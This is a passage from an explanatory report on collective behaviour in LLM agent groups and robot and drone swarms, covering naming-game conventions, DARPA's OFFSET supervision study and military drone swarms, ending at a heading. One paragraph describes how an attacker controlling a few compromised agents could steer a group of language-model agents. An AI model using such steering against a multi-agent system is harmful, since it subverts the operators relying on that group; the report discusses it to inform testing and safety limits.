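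Groups of up to 200 language-model agents agreed in a similar number of rounds. In the classical naming game, whose agents follow a simple programmed rule and can invent words, the number of meetings grows as $N^{3/2}$ for $N$ agents, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). At that rate, 200 agents would need about three times as many rounds as 24. The comparison is inexact because the language models chose from a fixed list.

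### A preference that no single agent had

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) then had the agents choose between only Q and M. They measured how often an agent with no memory chose M, and how often a whole group settled on it. The raw counts are in the supplement to their preprint, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
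|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from 50%. The group preference is overwhelming for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The preference comes from how agents react to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, chooses M next 84.8% of the time. When the two names are swapped throughout that history, it chooses Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the names alike would choose Q 84.8% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56.3% of the time in their third meeting. Their partners then see M more often and become more likely to use it, so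 the preference grows.

Some group preferences come from preferences that individual agents already have. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, which single agents already strongly preferred. With ten names, Llama 3 and 3.1 agents also had preferences before their first interaction. The two-name experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can develop a bias of its own.

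### An agent that passes and a group that fails

Suppose a specification says that a system must not favour either of two equally good options. A tester might ask one Llama 3.1 agent to choose thousands of times, with an empty memory each time. The tester would find that the agent chose each option about equally often, and would approve it. But a group of 24 such agents would choose the same option, M, every time.

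Giving the single agent a memory helps a tester predict the winner, but it isn't enough. After one meeting, Llama 3.1 agents lean very slightly towards Q, so a tester who stopped there would predict the wrong winner. The tester also needs to know how often each history occurs, which depends on what the other agents choose.

Flint and colleagues found a way to calculate this. They extracted the model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then simulated large groups from those probabilities without running the model again. For very large groups, they calculated how fast the share of agents with each history changes. In slightly different notation, their formula is

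$$\frac{ds_h}{dt}=\sum_{a,b}s_a s_b\,T_{ab\to h}-s_h$$

Here $s_h$ is the share of agents with history $h$, and $T_{ab\to h}$ is the chance that an agent with history $a$ has history $h$ after meeting an agent with history $b$. The sum adds the agents that finish a meeting with history $h$, and the last term subtracts the agents that started a meeting with history $h$. This is another use of counting abstraction.

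They applied the method to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, using socially sensitive pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, create one or reverse it. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

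Group size also affected which word the agents settled on. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until the same word won every time. For one combination of model and words, this took only two agents. For another, chance still affected the result in groups of around 10,000. A test with ten agents can therefore be misleading about how a thousand will behave, just as a bench test of ten sensors did not show how a hundred would behave in a potato field.

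### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group has agreed on one name, a few agents that always use the other can sometimes convert everyone else. Ashery and colleagues call these agents a committed minority. They looked for the smallest committed minority that would overturn the name a group had already agreed on.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
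|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M without any committed agents. If there were too few committed agents, the group ended up using both names. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold for committed members is about 25%.

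The 2% figure rests on only three runs. The Llama 3 agents in this test also remembered three meetings instead of five, so one meeting with a committed agent filled a third of their memory. For the other models, the team counted only reversals within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

An operator could use committed agents to steer a group away from an unwanted convention. An attacker could also steer the group by taking over a few agents, and would need fewer if the group already leaned toward the convention the attacker wanted. Anyone setting a safety limit on compromised agents would have to measure the threshold for the particular model and convention, because the thresholds found range from zero to two-thirds of the group.

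### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing their training data, which probably includes research on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and correctly stated that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

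In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the models were describing a game between two players. When they asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. Sticking to the first name that works is good advice for a pair, but it would prevent a large group from agreeing, because different pairs would stick to different names. Agents following a remembered script towards agreement would also not be expected to give up a successful convention when a minority challenged it.

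The reply is convincing about the group preference, because knowing the game wouldn't make an agent favour M. It is less convincing about whether the agents would form conventions in a game that was new to them. Inventing a game, as Barrie and Törnberg suggest, would test that better. The distinction matters less to an operator, because the agents still reach agreement even if their training data explains it.

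### Newer tests and mixed groups

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) repeated the naming game with 12 other models, again using 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models usually formed conventions. Six did so by the 50th meeting, the earliest the test could detect one. In the five cases with detailed records, the agents had matched from the first meeting.

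Every agent had seen the names in the same order, which could explain why they seemed to agree without negotiating. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own shuffled list. Those five models still agreed on a common name, but now took 75 to 129 meetings. Of the eight models tested with shuffled lists, seven agreed in every run and the eighth agreed in two of three. Part of the original speed had come from the shared order, an effect Ashery and colleagues had avoided by shuffling their lists from the start.

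The committed minority needed to change a group's convention also varied by model in this study. It was 20% for two models and 30% or 40% for five, while two models kept their convention even at 40%. The study has a single author and covers only models that fit on one consumer graphics card, so it supports the general finding but doesn't show what the most capable models would do.

Ashery and colleagues' models are now well out of date, and some newer work also relies on older models. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies agents linked in networks, which is closer to a physical swarm than letting any two agents meet. But it reuses the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted from their four models in 2025.

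A company might combine models from several suppliers, so a group's agents may not be identical. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games with mixed groups from seven model families, the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to larger models' stronger tendency to repeat the majority choice in their memory. Replacing a few agents with a more capable model could therefore change what the whole group does, even if the new agents aren't instructed to lead.

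The naming game is a very simple task. Agents choose from a short list, their choices affect nothing outside the game, and Ashery and colleagues limited each answer to six tokens (short pieces of text), which left almost no room for reasoning. The game can't be used to estimate the risk of harmful cooperation, because its agents have no chance to plan, divide up work or refuse. It does give a clear reason to test the group as well as its members.

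### No local rule to read

A Kilobot's designer can read its program to find out when it will stop. In the naming game, engineers wrote the scoring and the prompt but included no instruction such as "keep a name that worked". Ashery and colleagues had to sample thousands of choices to discover that habit. Evolved robot controllers are also hard to read, but their designers optimised them for one task and a fixed set of sensor values. When a language model writes a robot's controller, the robot follows a behaviour tree that someone can inspect, whereas in the naming game the model makes every choice itself.

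Measuring the missing rule works only in a very small game. With two names, each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five meetings has $4^5$ = 1,024 possible histories. With ten names, there are $100^5$, or 10 billion. Agents that exchange ordinary sentences have far too many possible histories to list.

A measured rule may also stop applying after a trivial edit to the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's tests, groups of Phi-3 agents formed a convention in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent's character in a sentence, but in none when it gave the same description in a table. Reformatting the prompt or updating the model may change how every agent responds, so an operator who does either would need to repeat the group tests.

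Operators of these agents have one advantage over operators of a physical swarm, because they can record everything each agent reads and writes. They could stop the run if they saw one name spreading, or give an agent the same history repeatedly to see how often it makes the same choice. Correcting the behaviour is harder because there is no faulty line of code to replace, so they would have to change the prompt, the model or the mix of agents and then run the whole group again.

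## One operator supervising a hundred robots

In most of the cases so far, people started a swarm and then mostly watched. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one person gave orders to about a hundred flying and driving robots throughout a mission. The programme began in 2017 and held six field experiments, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The last was in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The goal was to let infantry units use swarms of upwards of 250 drones in cities, according to Steinquest's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (2021). The fighting was simulated, with printed tags representing enemies, bombs and civilians.

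*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. Its authors belonged to the team led by Raytheon BBN, one of two that built swarms for OFFSET. Northrop Grumman led the other. On the last day the two teams put 321 robots in their launch areas, 140 from Raytheon's team and 181 from Northrop's, but no single person supervised them all. Raytheon's team had two commanders working at once and deployed only 110 of its 190 real and simulated vehicles.

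C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. Adams and colleagues list the vehicles for 14 of the team's 20 shifts, and none of the listed shifts with a single commander matches those numbers. The claim in their own title is smaller and better supported.

### Choosing plays from a map

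The commander worked indoors, out of sight of the robots, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Icons marked each robot's position, battery level and current task. To inspect a building, for example:

1. The commander points at the building and chooses "Surveil" from a menu of tactics.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picks suitable robots nearby, such as drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
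3. Each robot plans its own route and tries to get around anything that blocks it.
4. If a drone's battery runs low, another drone takes over.
5. The tactic disappears from the map when it is complete, or a synthetic voice announces that it failed.

The commander could also draw an area to search or name particular robots. The team had written a plan for much of the mission and rehearsed it in simulation, and the commander released it one phase at a time. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams compares this to selecting a play and making minor adjustments.

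The dispatcher makes this system more like a centrally led group than a flock. OFFSET is therefore good evidence about supervising a hundred fairly capable robots, but weaker evidence about controlling a group whose behaviour emerges from local rules.

"One operator" also leaves out the many other people on the team who ran the dispatcher, changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and told the commander what to do next. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 account of an OFFSET team, divides the people into five roles: swarm commander, swarm operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. It adds that the commander did not directly command the swarm.

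### Measuring the commander's workload

Adams and colleagues studied how often the commander was overloaded. They recorded heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, speech with a microphone, and background noise with a meter. Neural networks trained in earlier experiments turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. Every five seconds, the team combined these estimates and a value for visual effort into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

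Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores.) On 16 November, the commander was overloaded 16% of the time while distinguished visitors were watching and about 5% of the time after they left.

The number of robots doesn't explain the worst moments. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the mobile network kept failing and the commander was trying to get at most 30 simulated vehicles to accept orders. Half an hour later, the same commander had over 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the scores mostly stayed in the normal range. Simulated vehicles are easier to manage than real ones because they can't block each other, but the comparison still suggests that commanding vehicles that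 don't respond to orders is more tiring than commanding a larger number that do.

There are several reasons not to rely on the exact percentage:

- There were only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week.
- The headset had no eye tracker. The team filled in visual effort with a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, so a surge in visual work could not show up in the score.
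- The noise meter kept failing. In the five shifts where it worked at all, only 22% of its readings were usable, and the team replaced the rest with random values based on the good ones.
- Stress can look like physical effort. At 10:43 on 16 November, the physical score was 63 for a commander who was hardly exerting themselves, which helped push the overall score over the threshold.

The first of these matters most. The missing visual data probably makes the percentage too low at busy moments and stress makes it too high, but correcting for both would not show how a soldier with two weeks' training would cope. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 from the sensors. The study's only objective measurements are of workload, so they can't show whether missions went worse when the commander was overloaded.

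In The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams describes the work as a first step towards the data needed for large fleets of delivery drones, not a final solution.

### Why picking individual robots is so tiring

Both commanders said their workload rose when they had to choose vehicles one by one. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the research, explains this in terms of how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots.

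If the robots work independently, the operator's effort grows in proportion to their number. Suppose each robot needs 10 seconds of attention every five minutes. One person can then look after at most 30, and a hundred robots would need nearly 17 minutes of attention every five minutes. If the operator can draw an area on a map and leave the robots to divide it among themselves, the command takes the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred.

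Most real missions are in between, because the operator has to divide the swarm into groups. With five groups that stay apart, the operator has five things to manage. If the groups can get in each other's way, the operator also has to think about ten pairs of groups, and with ten groups there are 45 pairs.

The commanders at Fort Campbell moved between these situations. When the dispatcher chose the vehicles, a commander could send out dozens with one order. But the dispatcher sometimes treated real and simulated drones as interchangeable. On one shift, a commander had to search the launch area for simulated drones and decide on each drone separately, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

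### When the robots or the network failed

Robots stopped working for many reasons, some of them part of the exercise. A tag representing an enemy could "neutralise" a robot by Bluetooth, and the robot then had to return to the launch area or find a simulated medic. On 16 November, the team laid out 91 real robots and got 74 of them moving in the first 35 minutes, but simulated attacks quickly put many out of action. Others blocked each other's routes above the launch area.

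The worst real failures came the next day, in gusts of 28 miles per hour. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, and almost immediately drones of one older type, the 3DR Solo, began to fall. The headset wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions. The commander didn't start ordering the Solos back until 13:37, while colleagues were asking for them to be recalled. The team's main theory is that the wind tilted the drones further than their software allowed.

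At other times the positions arrived late. One commander recalled giving orders when the map was at least half a minute out of date, and said "We were flying blind." In half a minute, a drone flying at 5 metres per second could have moved 150 metres from its icon. The commander still had all the controls but no longer knew what they would affect.

### Four ways to influence a swarm

OFFSET's commanders could stop or redirect a single robot. In a swarm that relies on local rules, the operator usually has to use less direct methods, which Kolling and colleagues sort into four types.

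| Method | What the operator does | What the swarm does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching algorithms | Picks a behaviour, such as "spread out" or "gather" | Every node that receives the order starts following a different rule |
| Changing parameters | Adjusts a number in the rule, such as the desired distance to neighbours | The nodes keep the same rule but balance it differently |
| Steering selected nodes | Drives one or a few leaders | Nearby nodes react to the leaders, and others react to those nodes |
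| Altering the environment | Places a real or virtual marker | Only nodes that sense the marker respond |

None of these methods lets the operator directly set where the group ends up. When an operator orders a swarm to gather, each node moves according to which neighbours it can sense, so the same order may produce one cluster or three, depending on where the nodes started. The effect of changing a parameter can be even harder to predict, as when the flock in the first section broke up at a setting between two that worked. With leaders, the operator controls the leader exactly but the other nodes only through a chain of reactions. Markers don't change the nodes' rule, but the operator has to guess which nodes will pass close enough to detect them.

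Some OFFSET researchers tried to let the user specify something closer to the result itself. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws on a touchscreen, and software turns the drawing into a map of how much attention each area should get. Every rover receives the same map. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), each robot uses such a map to choose movements that bring the swarm's time in each place closer to the target, so the user doesn't decide which robot goes where or when. If the user gives one street 70% of the attention and another 30%, the swarm should spend its time in roughly those proportions.

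Direct comparisons between the four methods are rare. The first, in *Human-Swarm Interaction* by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, used a simulated swarm collecting food. Commands went either to robots the operator selected or to any that came near a virtual beacon. Untrained operators did better with selection, though both methods offered the same seven behaviours. That may not hold for very large swarms, where selecting robots takes longer. In another simulation, operators used virtual scent trails to guide up to 50,000 robots.

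The main question about leaders is whether the other nodes should know who is leading. According to the 2015 survey, people had better control when neighbours could recognise a leader and copy its heading. When the sensors were very inaccurate, a leader worked better if it looked like any other node and just shifted the average. Changing parameters is the least tested of the four methods, because designers normally set them before anyone operates the swarm.

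### When waiting works better than intervening

Most robots perform worse the longer an operator ignores them. The roboticist Katia Sycara and her colleagues noticed that a swarm can instead perform better when the operator delays a command, because the nodes need time to settle after the previous one. Sycara (2016) calls this neglect benevolence.

An early command can split a group, as in this invented example. Twenty drones hover in two groups of ten, one behind the other with a 10-metre gap. The front group receives the operator's orders immediately and relays them to the rear group three seconds later, but the relay works only if the gap is still within the radio range of 30 metres. Once both groups have the same order, the rear group flies 1 metre per second faster than the front until the gap is back to 10 metres.

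The operator orders the swarm to fly east at 5 metres per second. The front group leaves at once and the rear three seconds later, so the gap grows to 25 metres. The gap then takes 15 seconds to close, so the swarm settles 18 seconds after the order. The operator also wants to raise the speed to 10 metres per second.

| Time of the second order | Gap at that moment | Gap three seconds later | Result |
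|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 23 metres | 35 metres | The link breaks before the order reaches the rear |
| 10 seconds | 18 metres | 30 metres | The order only just gets through |
| 18 seconds | 10 metres | 25 metres | The swarm stays together |

In the first row, the rear group never receives the new speed, so it keeps falling further behind. Both orders were sensible, and every drone obeyed the orders it received. The operator's only mistake was giving the second order five seconds too early.

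Waiting can help even when the swarm is not at risk of splitting. Suppose a swarm is 100 metres wide and contracting towards 20 metres, halving the remaining difference every 10 seconds. The operator now wants it to be 40 metres wide.

| Time | Width if ordered to 40 metres at once | Width if ordered after 20 seconds | Width if ordered after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
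| 10 seconds | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 seconds | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 seconds | 47.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 seconds | 43.8 | 40 | 35 |

The swarm moves in faster under the old order because that order's target is further away. The best time to give the new order is when the swarm passes 40 metres. If the operator gives it straight away or waits too long, the swarm arrives later.

Kolling and colleagues describe two experiments on neglect benevolence with human operators. In 2012, Phillip Walker and colleagues had operators search for targets with a simulated swarm. Operators who gave frequent commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands. This was the first evidence of neglect benevolence, but it doesn't prove that frequent commands caused the poor results, because operators who were already struggling may have given more commands.

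The second experiment, by Sasanka Nagavalli and colleagues in 2015, tested timing more directly. Participants watched a swarm move towards one formation and had to choose when to redirect it to a second, so that it would get there as soon as possible. As in the table, the earliest moment was not always the best. People got closer to the best time with practice, and a display based on the swarm's control algorithm seemed to help. Nagavalli and colleagues had already proved that neglect benevolence exists in swarms whose motion follows linear equations, and had developed an algorithm that calculates the best time for such swarms. The survey reports the direction of the results but not their size, so it is hard to say how much an operator could gain by waiting.

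A real operator usually won't have such equations. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, how closely the nodes are following the intended direction, and how close together they are. In the example with two groups of drones, a display of the gap would have been enough.

Something similar may have happened at Fort Campbell. The commanders normally gave blocked vehicles time to get clear on their own. On 16 November, with visitors watching, the commander began issuing new orders early to clear the blockages, and several overloads followed. It's unclear from Adams and colleagues' data whether waiting would have cleared the launch area sooner. Waiting would have been the wrong choice the next day, when drones were falling and needed to land at once. An operator therefore has to tell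 whether a swarm is still settling or in trouble, and the two can look alike on a map.

### Recognising what a swarm is doing

People predict swarms poorly without practice, but they improve. In one experiment in the 2015 survey, participants saw a simulated swarm scattered among obstacles and chose whether it should disperse or gather to cover the most ground. They were right about 60% of the time at first, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 80% after 50 attempts. They had only two behaviours to choose from, whereas OFFSET had a menu of tactics.

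Operators may not need to see every robot. Another experiment compared three amounts of data. With the least, the operator received one robot's position at each time step. With a medium amount, the robots jointly calculated the swarm's centre and average heading and sent only those. With the most, every robot sent its position. Results with the medium and largest amounts showed no statistically significant difference.

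This is encouraging for swarms with weak radios, but it depends on the swarm staying together. Two tight groups 100 metres apart have their centre in the empty space between them, and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50 metres. An unbroken line of robots 173 metres long can have the same centre and standard deviation, so an operator who received only those two numbers could not tell whether the swarm had split. Sending a third number, such as how many robots are in the largest connected group, would help.

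Delay is more harmful than missing detail. In Walker and colleagues' 2012 experiment, performance fell as the delay between operator and swarm increased. A display that predicted the swarm's current position reduced this loss. Such a display would have been less useful at Fort Campbell, where the delay was unpredictable and some robots were stuck or had crashed. A prediction that assumed those robots were still flying would have put their icons in the wrong place.

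*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) offers design principles alongside a user study with volunteers. It warns that a complex swarm can distract users or fix their attention on one part of it, and recommends interactive displays, where clicking on something on a map changes the view. OFFSET's headset already did much of this, but the commanders still found it hard to stop to answer a colleague's question and then pick up where they had left off.

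*Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) compared people who only watched a swarm with people who worked alongside it. Their overall impressions were similar, but taking part changed how they judged particular behaviours. Onlookers' reactions may therefore mislead designers about what operators will think. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) considers how changes in a swarm's size affect its operator's workload. OFFSET's swarms changed size constantly as robots broke down, lost contact or ran out of battery. The paper draws on research into workload history, or how a busy or quiet spell affects a person's performance afterwards. The 3.1% average from Fort Campbell can't show such effects because it doesn't distinguish one long overload from many short ones.

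### Who gave the order

Barca points out in *A review of human swarm interaction* that one reason to keep a person in charge is so that someone can take responsibility for decisions in high-risk tasks. Supervising a swarm may or may not be enough to make someone legally to blame, and even the facts of a case could be hard to establish.

The interface gave commanders no real way to change the mission plan once the mission was under way. They could only stop individual tactics and issue new ones, often on a team leader's instructions. One commander said that a single wrong signal at the start could have very bad consequences. If a plan sent robots to the wrong place, its author, the team leader and the commander would all have had a part in it.

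On the final shift, the system's log did not record which of the two commanders had issued each tactic, and it omitted the tactics from the mission plan. Adams and colleagues could still work out when the plan was launched because an experimenter in the room took notes and recorded video of the display. An ordinary mission would have no experimenter, so the log would have to record who gave each order, on whose instructions, and what the map showed at the time.

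## Drone swarms in weapons tests and in combat

At Fort Campbell, printed tags stood in for enemies. Armed forces have also tested groups of drones and bombs on physical targets or used them in combat. The makers usually call these groups swarms. A person clearly picks the target in only a few of the cases made public by December 2026. In others, the weapons select targets within limits that people set beforehand, or it is unclear from the published accounts who or what makes the choice. The machines fly themselves and divide some of the work among themselves, but there is little evidence that they coordinate in ways nobody planned.

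Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, distinguishes three things that people often confuse. A hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes at the same time are a salvo. Drones can also follow a synchronised plan without communicating, which may look the same from the ground. In a swarm, the drones exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group.

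### Two bombs that missed their chosen targets

Golden Horde was a US Air Force programme for weapons that cooperate after release. It used Small Diameter Bombs fitted with a radio, a processor and a sensor that can find GPS jammers. According to DVIDS's *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, the bombs exchange data over a mesh network, in which each device can pass on messages for the others.

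On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of these bombs. AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, gives this account of the flight:

1. The bombs made contact with each other, and their sensors detected a GPS jammer.
2. They checked it against rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, and ruled it out as the highest-priority target.
3. Together they identified the two targets with the highest priority.
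4. Their new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, because of an "improper weapon software load".
5. Without updated target locations, they flew to a fail-safe location and hit that.

*Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021) counts the mission as a failure because the bombs hit the wrong target. That is right about the result, but it could suggest that the bombs chose badly. AFRL says the swarm logic worked, the software load was at fault, and the fallback did what its designers intended. Inside Defense also blames the software load, although it describes the jammers themselves as the higher-priority targets. Neither account includes flight data, so outsiders cannot check AFRL's claim that the bombs chose correctly.

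The break was apparently between two systems on the same bomb. If so, a ground test of one fully loaded bomb might have exposed it, just as testing one complete node might have exposed the logging fault in the potato field. According to Inside Defense, Colonel Garry Haase, who headed AFRL's munitions directorate, said the laboratory was fixing its software processes. The team then checked the new software on real hardware connected to a simulation.

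A fallback is harder to design for a bomb than for a quadcopter. Phillips and colleagues' drones could brake and hover when they detected danger, but a falling bomb has to land somewhere. The safety of the fail-safe location depends on what the planner knew when the bomb was loaded. This hardly matters on a test range, but in a war people could move into the area after the bomb is loaded.

### What people could change after release

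AFRL (2021) reports that four bombs tested on 19 February 2021 identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. The strikes support AFRL's explanation of the first test, since the bombs could now strike the targets they had selected.

In the final test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs. A ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight and directed them to act on it, according to AFRL (2021). People could therefore redirect the weapons after release if the radio link worked. AFRL doesn't report testing an order to abort.

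People made most of the decisions in advance. The bombs selected from a list of approved "plays", which are set behaviours that a group can switch on or off under defined conditions. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they stayed within that list and the preloaded rules. Within those limits, however, the bombs selected their own targets without a person approving each one.

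AFRL had no plans to put the technology into service on these bombs, and after the third flight the programme moved to a simulation system called the Colosseum. The tests covered only three flights and twelve bombs, enough to show that the method can work but far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Drones over Gaza

In May 2021, the Israeli military flew small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza, each watching its own patch of land. When the military detected a rocket or mortar launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the source. This is The Times of Israel's account, which UAS Vision carried. If it is complete, the quadcopters worked much like the motes at Twentynine Palms, as sensors that reported to others.

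Defense Update describes a more capable unit, a mortar company that the paratroopers had converted into a "Seek-and-Destroy" company. Its drones operated in groups to gather intelligence, find targets and deliver precision attacks. Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, supplied the first drones and helped integrate them. Daily Alert's summary of the reporting (2021) credits the unit with more than 30 missions and dozens of targets, and adds that the drones assessed the damage after each strike. The summary mentions "targets selected for engagement" but does not specify whether a person or a program selected them.

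These accounts may describe different missions, or one may describe what the unit could do and the other what it mostly did. The number of drones in a group isn't public. Much of the story also comes from one officer. According to TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat*, the news site Walla relied on a company commander, identified only as Major M., who was describing his own unit's success.

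Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021) called Israel's operation the first use of a "true drone swarm" in combat. But five years later, it was still unclear how the drones communicated, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times. A commander could have assigned each drone a patch of land before take-off, in which case the drones would not have needed to communicate with each other.

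Israeli Military Intelligence called the campaign the world's "first AI war", which probably helped spread the swarm story. The blog Israel Ayer y Hoy (2021) links the phrase to the use of satellite and aerial images to locate launchpads, so the phrase is not evidence of how the quadcopters coordinated.

### Waiting for the operator in Ukraine

Even the smallest attack drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. Ukrainian companies are trying to let one person control several drones instead. Sine Engineering, based in Lviv, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary") for small attack drones that pilots normally fly using a live camera view. The drones find their own way to a chosen area and circle there, communicating by radio. They strike only when ordered to, and only targets the operator has identified.

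While the drones circle, the operator has some time to think and can prevent a strike by not ordering it, at least until the batteries run out. The Straits Times doesn't say whether the operator can recall a drone after ordering a strike. It quotes a National Guard operator who found Pasika highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for drones sent one at a time. This account is useful, but it doesn't show how much the drones coordinated with each other.

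*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 6 November, describes group control of cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each one by hand only in the last minutes of its mission.

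Those last minutes limit how many drones one person can handle. If each drone needs three minutes of manual flying, the drones have to arrive at least three minutes apart, so one operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are in the air. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but doesn't give the starting number. Flying without GPS protects the drones from GPS jamming, but the ministry goes further and calls them invulnerable to electronic warfare. They also depend on what it calls secure communications, which an enemy can try to jam.

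Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, leaves more decisions to its drones. Its first reported success, in September 2025, involved one operator, one scout drone and two bombers. The operator used the scout to find a target, and the bombers attacked it automatically. According to Militarnyi, the operator of Swarmer's system, Styx, sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can divide up scouting and striking, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate command for every decision.

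The two accounts differ on what the operator chooses. In one, the operator picks a particular vehicle through the scout's camera, while in the other the operator marks an area. Marking an area leaves open what the drones will find there, so it matters a great deal whether anyone confirms the target before the bombers attack. Neither account makes that clear for every mission.

Swarmer says it has tested up to 25 drones. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because radio networks are hard to scale up. Three drones form three pairs that might need to exchange data, while 25 form 300. A mesh network doesn't need a direct link for every pair, but it still has to get the data through despite enemy jamming.

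### A queue held together by sight

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. According to The Straits Times, each drone has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target, an orange one the next, and so on. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may move ahead of its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same.

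In a hypothetical example of this fault, each drone attacks the target ranked just below the target of the drone ahead. A drone that sees no drone ahead attacks the top target. Four drones are on their way when the orange one loses sight of the red one in smoke.

| Drone | Intended target | Target after orange loses sight of red |
|---|---|---|
| Red | First | First |
| Orange | Second | First |
| Yellow | Third | Second |
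| Green | Fourth | Third |

Two drones attack the first target and none attacks the fourth. The yellow and green drones can both see the drone ahead and follow their rule correctly, but they still end up at the wrong targets. Hop counts in a Kilobot swarm fail in much the same way, because each robot bases its count on a neighbour's. The weakness also seems hard to separate from the useful part of the design, because a drone meant to replace a lost predecessor needs some way to tell whether the predecessor has gone or is just out of view.

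The published description doesn't cover who sets the order of targets, how many drones fly together, or whether anyone can call them back. There is no official Russian account to compare it with. Visual signals between drones are attractive because radio jamming can't block them.

Missiles can attack targets in order without this kind of interaction. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can also attack in salvoes, with the first missile taking the highest-priority target and the second the next. Russia's large raids with Shahed drones are simpler still. Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds share out targets or reorganise an attack in flight, though some decoys may relay communications. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026) reported the analyst Rob Lee's view that Russia already uses AI-equipped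 Geran drones (the Russian version of the Shahed) against Kyiv, and that automatic target recognition still makes many errors. A drone can use that kind of AI without coordinating with other drones.

### Five drones, five aim points and one button

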